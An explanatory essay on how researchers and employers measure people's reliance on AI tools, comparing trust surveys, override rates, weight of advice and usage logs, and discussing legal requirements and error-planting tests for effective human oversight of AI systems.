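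Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. Within one year, heavier users tend to like AI more, but between 2024 and 2025 liking fell across the whole group as use grew. To find out whether using AI changes a person's trust, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, and preferably have their usage logs as well.

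### What only a question can reach

Self-report is most useful for things that people know and computers don't record, most clearly a person's reasons for overriding a tool or opening it. People may later give neater reasons than they had at the time, so it is best to ask soon after the decision and about a particular case. "Why did you reject this recommendation?" is easier to answer truthfully than "Why do you usually reject recommendations?"

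Before an insurer introduces a tool, it has no logs or overrides to examine, but it can ask assessors what they expect the tool to do well and badly. Their answers may explain later behaviour, and the insurer can correct mistaken expectations before assessors start using the tool.

People are much less reliable about their own skill. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that compared how well people thought they understood AI with how well they did on a test. The correlation was close to zero (0.055), though all three studies came from the same research programme. An employer would therefore learn very little about assessors' skill with AI by asking them how good they are at using it.

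Questions can also uncover use that no official log contains, such as an assessor consulting a chatbot on her own phone. If staff fear punishment, an employer can use a method that hides individual answers. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have used a private chatbot account for a claim." If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of staff have done so. The method needs large groups for a precise estimate, and the employer can't use it to compare one person's hidden use with their trust or overrides, because it doesn't identify who used a chatbot.

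## Whether the four measures capture one thing

The claims assessor looked like a committed user by one measure and a mild sceptic by another, but a single person can't show whether the measures capture the same thing. Researchers test this by comparing the measures across large groups, and many conclude that the measures capture different things. Their argument has four steps:

1. If two measures capture the same construct, they should correlate strongly across people, and a change that moves one should move the other.
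2. The measures of reliance often do neither.
3. Random error in the measures is too small to explain this.
4. The measures therefore capture different constructs.

The rule about strong correlations is reasonable, but it assumes that people differ enough in their reliance for the measures to detect. Suppose 40 rooms are all within half a degree of 20°C, and each has two ordinary thermometers. The warmest room according to one set of thermometers would often not be the warmest according to the other, although both sets measure temperature. Similarly, if everyone in an experiment relied on the AI about equally, even good measures of reliance would correlate weakly.

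A strong correlation between two measures doesn't prove that they capture the same thing. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but height and weight are different properties. Some measures of reliance also correlate by definition. For yes-or-no recommendations, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated however people respond to the advice.

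### How closely the measures agree

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared three measures in one experiment. The 298 people who completed it imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 students and decided whether each was likely to graduate or drop out. They also saw an AI prediction for each student, and 11 of the 15 predictions were right. About half gave their own answer before they saw the prediction. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

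| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust and agreement rate | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Stated trust and switch rate | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that stated trust accounts for about 6% of the variation in how often people agreed or switched. Spillner and colleagues note that researchers usually want a correlation above 0.70, or at least 0.50, before treating two measures as capturing the same construct. They conclude that stated trust and reliance are related but distinct.

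The agreement and switch rates seem to pass that test largely because of how they are calculated. Both use the same final decisions, and every switch to the AI's answer raises both. The published averages suggest that people first agreed with the AI on about 59% of cases and switched in about 35% of the rest. If every participant had had exactly those probabilities, chance alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.65 between the two rates. The observed correlation of 0.70 is therefore very weak evidence that they capture one trait.

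Other research finds a weak link between trust and behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies of trust and "dependence", which it defines as using automation or acting on its recommendations. The average correlation across people was quite low. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) gives figures from an earlier review of the same question. The 25 correlations in that review ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight were negative. Their weighted average was 0.15 (the discussion gives 0.13).

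Some recent results are higher. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between trust in an AI and agreement with it. Kopka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between trust in a piece of health advice and switching to it. Spillner's correlation is lower than both, and all three are well below 0.70.

### Changes that move one measure more than another

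Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that made automation more reliable, and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. This difference in speed isn't enough to show that trust and dependence are separate constructs, though it is sometimes taken as further evidence that they are. Two measures of the same thing can rise at different rates if their scales differ. A Fahrenheit reading rises 1.8 degrees for every degree Celsius, and both scales measure temperature.

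The reliability experiments give some support to a common cause, since trust and dependence rose together. They also show that two measures can rank tools the same way without ranking people the same way. Suppose assessors try three pricing tools. Average trust is 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and average agreement is 60%, 70% and 80%, so both measures put the tools in the same order. But among the assessors who use any one tool, those who trust it most may agree with it no more often than their colleagues do. An insurer could then use a trust survey to choose a tool, but not to find the assessors who accept too much of its advice.

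Stronger evidence that the measures capture different things comes from changes that affect one measure but not another, or that move them in unexpected directions. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, asking participants for a first answer raised over-reliance but had no general effect on stated trust. Participants who felt they knew the subject reported more trust but didn't follow the AI more often. Patton describes a study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which a heavier workload lowered people's trust in an automated system and also made them look at it less. Lower trust would normally lead people to look more, but these participants had less attention to spare.

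A conversation can also change what people think of an adviser without clearly changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, analysed data from 572 participants. Most had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. The rest acted as advisers.

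People rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.35, a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between these donation averages was statistically significant.

The experiment is weaker evidence against a single construct than it first appears, because the two kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. When they named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. Suppose people had planned to give £26, heard a suggestion of £36, and gave it a weight of 0.45 if it came from the AI and 0.30 if it came from a person, as in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment. People advised by the AI would then donate only £1.50 more than those advised by a person. The difference rises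 to about £1.90 after allowing for how often each kind of adviser named a sum. Each group's average donation had a margin of error of about £4 either way, so the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

A better test would use the first preferences that Maier and colleagues collected. The adviser named a sum in 142 conversations, so an analyst could calculate weight of advice (WOA) for most of them and compare it with each person's trust rating. The published results compare trust only with self-reported influence. Trust correlated at 0.17 with how much people said the AI had changed their mind, and at 0.42 with how much they said a human adviser had.

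### How much measurement error explains

Random error weakens correlations. If an assessor would rate her trust at 4 one day and 5 the next, or happens to receive unusually easy claims, her scores partly reflect chance. Psychologists describe this with reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people. (This is a different idea from the reliability of a machine.) A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

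corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the agreement rate a reliability of 0.5, correcting for measurement error raises their correlation from 0.25 to 0.25 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.37. Measurement error would then explain little of the gap between 0.25 and the 1.0 we would expect if both measured the same thing.

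The assumed reliability of 0.5 may be too high for an agreement rate based on only 15 decisions. If all of Spillner's participants had been equally likely to agree with the AI, and all the cases equally easy to agree on, chance alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 0.114. The observed standard deviation was only slightly larger, at about 0.125, which implies a reliability of only about 0.17.

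| Behavioural measure | Reliability | Corrected correlation with stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, all cases equally easy to agree on | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Agreement rate, if its reliability were twice as high | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Switch rate, from about six disagreements per person | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The table keeps the questionnaire's reliability at 0.9. The value of 0.17 is probably too low, because some students' records must have been easier to agree on than others, which narrows the spread that chance would produce. Measurement error could still hide a moderate relationship between trust and behaviour, but it is much less likely to hide a perfect one. For an observed correlation of 0.25 to reflect a true correlation of 1.0, the agreement rate would need a reliability of about 0.07, meaning that 93% of its variance would be noise.

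More decisions per person would make the measure much more reliable. If reliability is 0.17 with 15 decisions, reaching 0.8 would take nearly 300 similar decisions from each person. That is impractical in a half-hour online experiment, but an assessor may make that many in a few weeks. However, *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* notes that most evidence on whether people avoid or prefer algorithms comes from one-shot decisions.

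Researchers also weaken the correlation when they compare a general attitude with a specific act. An assessor's general view of machines does little to predict whether she will accept one estimate for one dented door. This may be why, in Kopka and colleagues' study, general readiness to trust technology predicted switching much less well than trust in the particular advice did. Researchers should therefore compare a survey about the pricing tool as a whole with an average over many claims, and a question about one estimate with what the assessor did with that estimate.

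Some older studies also found high correlations, which would support a single construct, but the best known is too small to help decide the question. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II*, trust and use of the automation correlated at 0.71 in one experiment and −0.16 in the other. Patton lists only six people for the 0.71 result, which gives a 95% range of about −0.24 to 0.97, and the other experiment also had six.

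Correlations vary in larger samples too. In a study of 360 people by Chien and colleagues, included in Patton's list, trust correlated at 0.30 with following a less extensive form of automation and at 0.09 with following a more extensive one. Random error would have to be much greater in the second case to explain the difference. It is at least as likely that the strength of the link depends on the task.

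### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

If the measures capture different things, some disagreements between researchers may come from their choice of measure. The obvious candidate is the dispute over whether people avoid or prefer algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm aversion* (2015) found aversion by recording which forecaster people chose, while Logg and colleagues found appreciation by recording how far people moved their estimates.

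One assessor could produce both results while holding the same beliefs. Suppose she thinks her own estimates have a typical error of 15, the tool's 20 and a colleague's 30, and that the errors are independent. The formula for the best weight gives 0.36 for the tool's advice and 0.20 for the colleague's, so a researcher who measures WOA will conclude that she prefers algorithms to people. But if the researcher asks her to choose between the tool's figure and her own, she should choose her own and will seem averse to algorithms.

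The two methods differ here in what they compare as well as in how they record the answer. WOA is used to compare the tool with another adviser, while the choice is between the tool and the assessor's own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate.

Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe a similar conflict between findings. In studies of forecasting from a set of clues, people preferred algorithms until they received feedback on the outcomes, and then preferred human judgment. Studies of forecasting from past values, such as last year's monthly sales, had found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the results differed because the first group of studies had asked people to choose a forecaster and the second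 had measured how they took advice.

People's stated preferences can also be a poor guide to how they use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people which source they preferred for forecasts of world events. They preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how persuasive they found each source's advice. Persuasiveness depended more on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

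The choice of measure can't fully explain this, however. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss some of the questions with an adviser. In the experiment comparing advisers, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. With only two options, nobody could move part of the way toward the advice, so a preference for AI isn't confined to WOA. Jones and colleagues describe these percentages as how often people "trusted" the adviser, although the percentages measure what people did.

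Two large meta-analyses allow a broader comparison. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI overall, with an average d of −0.21. Negative values mean that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans. Resistance to AI, they argue, is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Their results by type of response are:

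| Type of response | All years | 2015–2019 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective (feelings) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behavioural | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Cognitive (beliefs and judgments) | −0.11 | −0.31 | 0.02 |

People's feelings about AI were clearly more negative than their beliefs about it. Behaviour fell between the two and did not differ significantly from feelings (p = 0.11). In a separate comparison, aversion was −0.14 in the 67 effects with a behavioural outcome and −0.23 in the others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

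All three types of response became more favourable over time: feelings by 0.43, beliefs by 0.33, and behaviour by only 0.13. This resembles the finding that trust responds to reliability faster than dependence does. The behavioural estimate for 2015–2019 is imprecise, though, and the later studies may have covered different products.

The other meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies and reports that appreciation of AI was more pronounced for attitudes than for behaviour. It puts all attitudes in one category, whereas Zehnle and colleagues separate affective from cognitive results and found that feelings were more negative than behaviour. If we combine their affective and cognitive results, weighted by the number of effects, the average is −0.22, the same as for behaviour, so the two meta-analyses still differ on whether attitudes are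 more favourable to AI than behaviour is.

A third study, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated the content. This is closer to the result of *AI aversion or appreciation?*, where people were also more favourable to AI when they didn't have to act.

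The situation seems to matter more than the type of measure. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and didn't think the decision needed to be tailored to an individual, but preferred humans in all other situations (d = −0.50). That difference of 0.77 is several times larger than the one between behaviour and either kind of attitude in Zehnle and colleagues' results.

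None of this directly tests the explanation based on choice and WOA. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists the papers by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues among the included studies, but its coding separates only behaviour from attitudes, so choosing a forecaster and moving an estimate both count as behaviour. In *Meta-analysis*, a call for data, Shalvi (2023) proposed a more useful division into choices between sources, attitudes, and changes of answer measured by WOA. Sorting studies this way would let researchers check whether choices show aversion and estimates show appreciation even when the tasks are alike.

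### One disposition, separate constructs or one process

The weak correlations have three main interpretations. People might have a single disposition to rely on AI that every measure captures badly. The measures might capture separate constructs that influence one another. Or they might record different stages of one process, in which a person opens a tool, reads its output, revises a judgment and acts.

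The claim that all four measures capture a single disposition is the hardest to defend. It can explain the low correlations between them, because the measures are noisy, and it can explain why trust and dependence both rise when automation improves. But it can't easily explain why asking people for a first answer raised over-reliance and left trust unchanged. It also doesn't fit the behavior of judges who followed more recommendations to detain defendants just before an election and then went back to normal.

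The idea that the measures capture separate constructs fits these selective effects well. It also fits cases where people trust a source for one reason and use it for another. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but were often too embarrassed to ask them for help. The students used AI heavily because it was private and always available. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the students' use was self-reported rather than logged, but the explanation is plausible.

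The process interpretation explains why the constructs are related, which calling them separate does not. It resembles Lee and See's account of how beliefs lead, through attitudes and intentions, to behaviour. Three of the measures record successive stages. A usage log records whether the assessor opened the tool, WOA records how far she revised her estimate, and the override rate records what she finally did. Stated trust isn't one of the stages, but it may influence each of them.

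Distant stages of a process can correlate weakly even when each stage is closely connected to the next. Suppose that using an AI tool has four stages, from opening it to acting on its output, and that each stage correlates at 0.6 with the next and depends directly only on the one before it. Opening the tool would then correlate with acting on its output at only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. A researcher who measured only the first and last stages might wrongly conclude that they were almost unrelated.

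Some evidence suggests that the stages share causes. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask an AI for advice. The researchers recorded whether people asked and, if they did, how closely their final plan matched the AI's text. People who were confident in their own planning asked less often and copied less when they did ask, while people who were confident in the AI did more of both. Patton likewise reports that people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, which may be one reason trust alone predicts use so poorly.

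Trust can also correlate positively with behaviour at one stage and negatively at another. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often but used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Patton found a similar average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at automation, though from only 41 people.

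This checking limits how strongly trust can correlate with agreement. Suppose a tool is right on 80% of claims. An assessor who trusts it completely accepts every recommendation, while a distrustful colleague who checks every claim without error accepts 80%. If the tool is right on 98% of claims, their agreement rates are 100% and 98%, although their attitudes and working methods still differ greatly. With a very accurate tool, the override rate is a poor measure of trust unless distrustful people also reject correct advice.

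Not every tool follows the same sequence. A drug alert appears without the doctor opening anything, and when a system shows no message, there is nothing to read. Each stage may also have different causes. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 military aviators in a simulator. They were more likely to switch on automation themselves in fast-changing tasks such as tracking, and more likely to accept the system's prompts to use it when their workload was high. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in the system predicted use, but a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a correlation of 0.25.

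On balance, the process interpretation explains the most. It also supports a weaker version of the original conclusion, in which the measures record different but related things, so none can replace another. The low correlations alone don't establish this, because they are partly due to noise in the measures, and the selective effects are better evidence for it.

### Comparisons that researchers have hardly made

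The evidence covers the six possible pairs of measures very unevenly:

| Pair | Comparisons on the same people |
|---|---|
| Stated trust and override or agreement rate | Many experiments, mostly with low to moderate correlations |
| Stated trust and usage | A few small experiments, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.71 |
| Stated trust and WOA | Little direct evidence; Himmelstein and Budescu compared stated preferences with the effect of advice |
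| Usage and override rate | Little; Ranes and colleagues compared time spent using automation with responses to its prompts |
| WOA and override rate at work | Hardly any |
| WOA and usage log | Hardly any |

WOA is the least connected to the other measures because it needs a first estimate, which few workplaces record. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether an assessor who moves 30% of the way towards advice in a laboratory will override more recommendations at work than a colleague who moves 60%. Logs are also hard to match with the other measures. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, records of chatbot conversations show what users say next but little of their private beliefs and later decisions.

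An insurer could fill much of this gap without a laboratory. On a random tenth of claims, each assessor would enter her own estimate before seeing the tool's, so that the insurer could calculate her WOA. It would calculate her override rate from the other claims, because estimating first might change how she treats the advice. The insurer already has the usage log, and could add a short trust survey before the study begins, so that she doesn't answer merely to justify decisions she has already made.

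With 200 assessors, a correlation of 0.2 between any two measures would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.33. If each assessor had handled several hundred claims, this would rule out the correlation of 0.5 that some researchers accept as a minimum. The insurer could also change which option the software preselects for a random half of the staff. If the override rate changed while WOA and stated trust stayed the same, the difference between the measures could not be due to studying different people.

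## Which measures predict good oversight

Even if the insurer ran that study and found that assessors with a high WOA also have low override rates, it wouldn't know which of them catch the tool's mistakes, because neither measure accounts for whether the tool was right. To choose or train people to oversee an AI system, an employer needs a measure with predictive validity, and must first decide what the measure should predict.

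### What an overseer should achieve

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, so the two together may do better than either could alone.

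An assessor whose tool makes a recommendation on every claim should therefore notice and correct wrong recommendations without changing right ones. She also needs to keep her own skill so that she can assess claims when the tool breaks down.

When a tool is accurate, rejecting its correct recommendations can do more harm than missing its errors. Suppose the tool is wrong on 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. An assessor catches 7 of the 10 errors but also rejects 5% of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 50. The final answers contain about 53 mistakes, compared with 10 from the tool alone. To avoid making things worse, she could reject no more than 7 of the 990, or about 0.7%.

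If her override only sends the claim to a colleague, the false alarms take up time but don't reduce accuracy. The colleague would receive about 57 claims, 7 of which needed attention.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to the task of finding inaccurate and unfair outputs, so the overseer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones (d′) matters as well as their readiness to override. Unfair outputs are harder to catch one at a time. A rejected loan application may look reasonable until someone compares it with a thousand others, so Gaube and colleagues assign some of this work to people who monitor results over days or weeks.

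They also point out that success depends on whether an error is detectable and the available interventions work. If the tool has misread a photograph that the assessor never sees, a low catch rate reflects the design of the job more than her ability.

### Whether a person really reviewed the decision

Legal requirements often focus instead on whether a person genuinely took part in the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) distinguishes meaningful oversight, in which a person has the power and position to monitor a system properly, from effective oversight, in which that person's involvement improves outcomes. An assessor who reads every file carefully but misses eight of the tool's ten mistakes provides meaningful oversight that is not very effective.

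Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

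EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to Article 14, although a new clause lets the Commission limit several requirements for products where other EU laws give equal protection. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

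Article 14 mentions the power to override but sets no override rate or minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. It doesn't mention WOA, usage logs or trust surveys. The Commission's guidelines on applying this part of the Act, which it has yet to issue, could be more specific.

In the UK, special rules for automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. New provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026 made fully automated decisions easier to use, subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on them the following month. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the reviewer to be trained to understand the system, to consider the relevant data, and to have the authority to change the decision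 before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved.

The draft names none of the four measures of reliance. The ICO's older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, comes closer by calling for analysis of how many times reviewers accepted or rejected the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may legally count as fully automated. The second condition matters because good reviewers of an accurate tool will also agree with it nearly every time.

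An overall override rate can hide decisions that nobody properly reviewed. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications that recruitment software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. If the software marks 30 candidates green and 70 red, and the manager rejects 12 of the greens and all the reds, her override rate is 12%, which makes her look engaged even though she only glanced at 70 of the 100 applications.

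These regulators therefore come close to using only one of the four measures, the override rate, and mainly as a prompt for further questions. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the new guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, so the tests may become more exact. For now, an employer could pass them without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

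### Trust and how closely people watch

A trust survey would be useful to an employer if it predicted how closely people monitor a system. Muir and Moray found that operators in a simulated plant used automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it. High trust could therefore be a warning sign, since the people who trust a tool most may be the least likely to notice when it fails.

The result concerns monitoring, though, and an operator can look at a system often without finding its errors. Trust also responded to things that matter little for safety. It fell after any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, and distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component. If the claims assessor sees her tool get the colour of a car wrong, she may trust its prices less, even though the two are unrelated. The experiments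 were also very small.

Better evidence on experienced staff comes from British railways, where software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) directs trains along their timetabled routes. Signallers watch it and step in when they disagree. Researchers observed 21 signallers in four control centres, for 90 minutes at a time, and noted every five seconds what each was doing. The signallers also rated 19 statements about the software, including "I trust ARS".

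On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time purely monitoring and 9% intervening. The researchers compared people who had worked at the same workstation at the same time of day, to allow for differences between workstations. Signallers who intervened little reported more trust than those who intervened a lot. They were also more likely to agree that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. But trust had no detectable relationship with monitoring, which doesn't match the result from the simulated plant.

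The main comparison involved only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened often. The researchers ran 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity. About three would appear significant by chance, and nine did, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. Intervention also wasn't a very stable trait. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened much more on one day than on the other, though both days were running smoothly.

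The study also can't show whether the trusting signallers were better overseers, because the researchers didn't score the interventions as right or wrong. A signaller who intervenes often may be preventing delays, or may be intervening on routes that the software would have handled well. The results on understanding do suggest that employers may learn more about oversight from staff surveys by asking a question such as "Do you know when the tool is likely to be wrong?" than by asking "Do you trust it?"

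### Frequent overrides and their results

Researchers have evidence on how override rates relate to real outcomes. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers could still hire anyone, and the researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

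Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who went against the hiring test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers had made these exceptions because they had useful information that the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Employers also care about productivity, but the researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter employment in return for higher productivity.

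So a high override rate predicted worse results in this setting, partly because the test was good. Introducing it had lengthened workers' average tenure by about 15%, and someone who often departs from good advice will usually get worse results. In Allegheny County, where some of the displayed scores were faulty, departing from the score was often right.

A short formula explains why the override rate can't settle the matter alone. For yes-or-no decisions:

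change in correct decisions = number of overrides × (2q − 1)

Here q is the share of overrides in which the tool was wrong. Each override of a wrong recommendation gains a correct decision, and every other override loses one. Ana's q is 0.6 for her 15 overrides, so she gained 3 correct decisions compared with always following the tool. Ben's q is 0.2 for his 15, so he lost 9. Whether a person's overrides improve the results overall depends only on q, while the number of overrides scales the gain or loss.

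People differ greatly in q. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail study, most judges' overrides were no better than random ones, but 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to use relevant private information more and to overreact less to striking events. Telling all judges to override less would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

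The study also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an override was right. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The researchers had to estimate these missing outcomes using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Few employers have enough cases or statisticians to do the same for their own staff.

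### Frequent use and unaided skill

A usage log might predict the third outcome, whether people keep their skill. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps with those from the three months after.

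The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% before (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying if the AI caused it.

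There are other possible causes. All four centres introduced the tool, so there was no control group that continued without it. The centres didn't randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with AI, and those examined without it may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors also became much busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Six months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

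The study provides even less support for frequency of use as a predictor, because it compared periods before and after the tool arrived, not frequent users with infrequent ones. To test the link, a hospital would need each doctor's usage log and regular sessions with the tool switched off, preferably with some doctors randomly assigned to start using the tool later.

There is even less evidence on use for the other two outcomes. Experienced users of coding agents interrupt them more often, but the logs don't show whether those users miss fewer errors.

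### Weight of advice and errors at work

No known study links a person's WOA in the laboratory to the errors that person later catches at work. The closest evidence comes from Logg and colleagues' experiment, in which national security professionals' low WOA hurt their accuracy, but the experiment measured accuracy only on the same laboratory tasks.

It isn't clear whether a low WOA should predict better or worse oversight, because an assessor who resists the tool's wrong estimates will also resist its right ones. A more promising score would compare how people respond to advice that the researcher knows to be good or bad. An assessor who moves 60% of the way towards good estimates and 20% of the way towards bad ones is telling them apart, while a colleague who moves 40% of the way towards both has the same average but isn't. It is still unknown whether that difference would predict performance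 at work, but it at least measures a skill that an overseer needs.

### Planting known errors

An employer can test oversight directly, without a predictor, by planting errors and counting how many are caught. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who flag the picture see a message explaining that it was a test, and the software reports any misses. Supervisors can use the results to decide who needs more training.

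Airports need such tests partly because real weapons are so rare, and rarity itself makes people miss things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

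Later work by Wolfe and colleagues found the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners. When targets are rare, people more readily conclude that nothing is there. In signal detection terms, they mostly raise their threshold for reporting a target, although they can still distinguish targets from harmless objects. As AI tools improve, their errors will become rarer too, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

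In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

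In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. All 44 had trained in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice.

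Both experiments show how wrong advice affects doctors as a group, but three planted errors are too few to score any one doctor. A doctor who caught two of the three could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 21% to 94%.

Regulators have begun to suggest something similar. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. It also lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO doesn't explain how to run one or how many attempts it would take.

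### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of claims and an assessor handles 1,000. There will be about 10 errors. If she catches 7, her observed catch rate is 70%, but 10 cases are too few to be sure of the true one. A common formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96. For 7 out of 10, the range is about 40% to 89%, so she may be missing anywhere from about 11% to 60% of the tool's errors.

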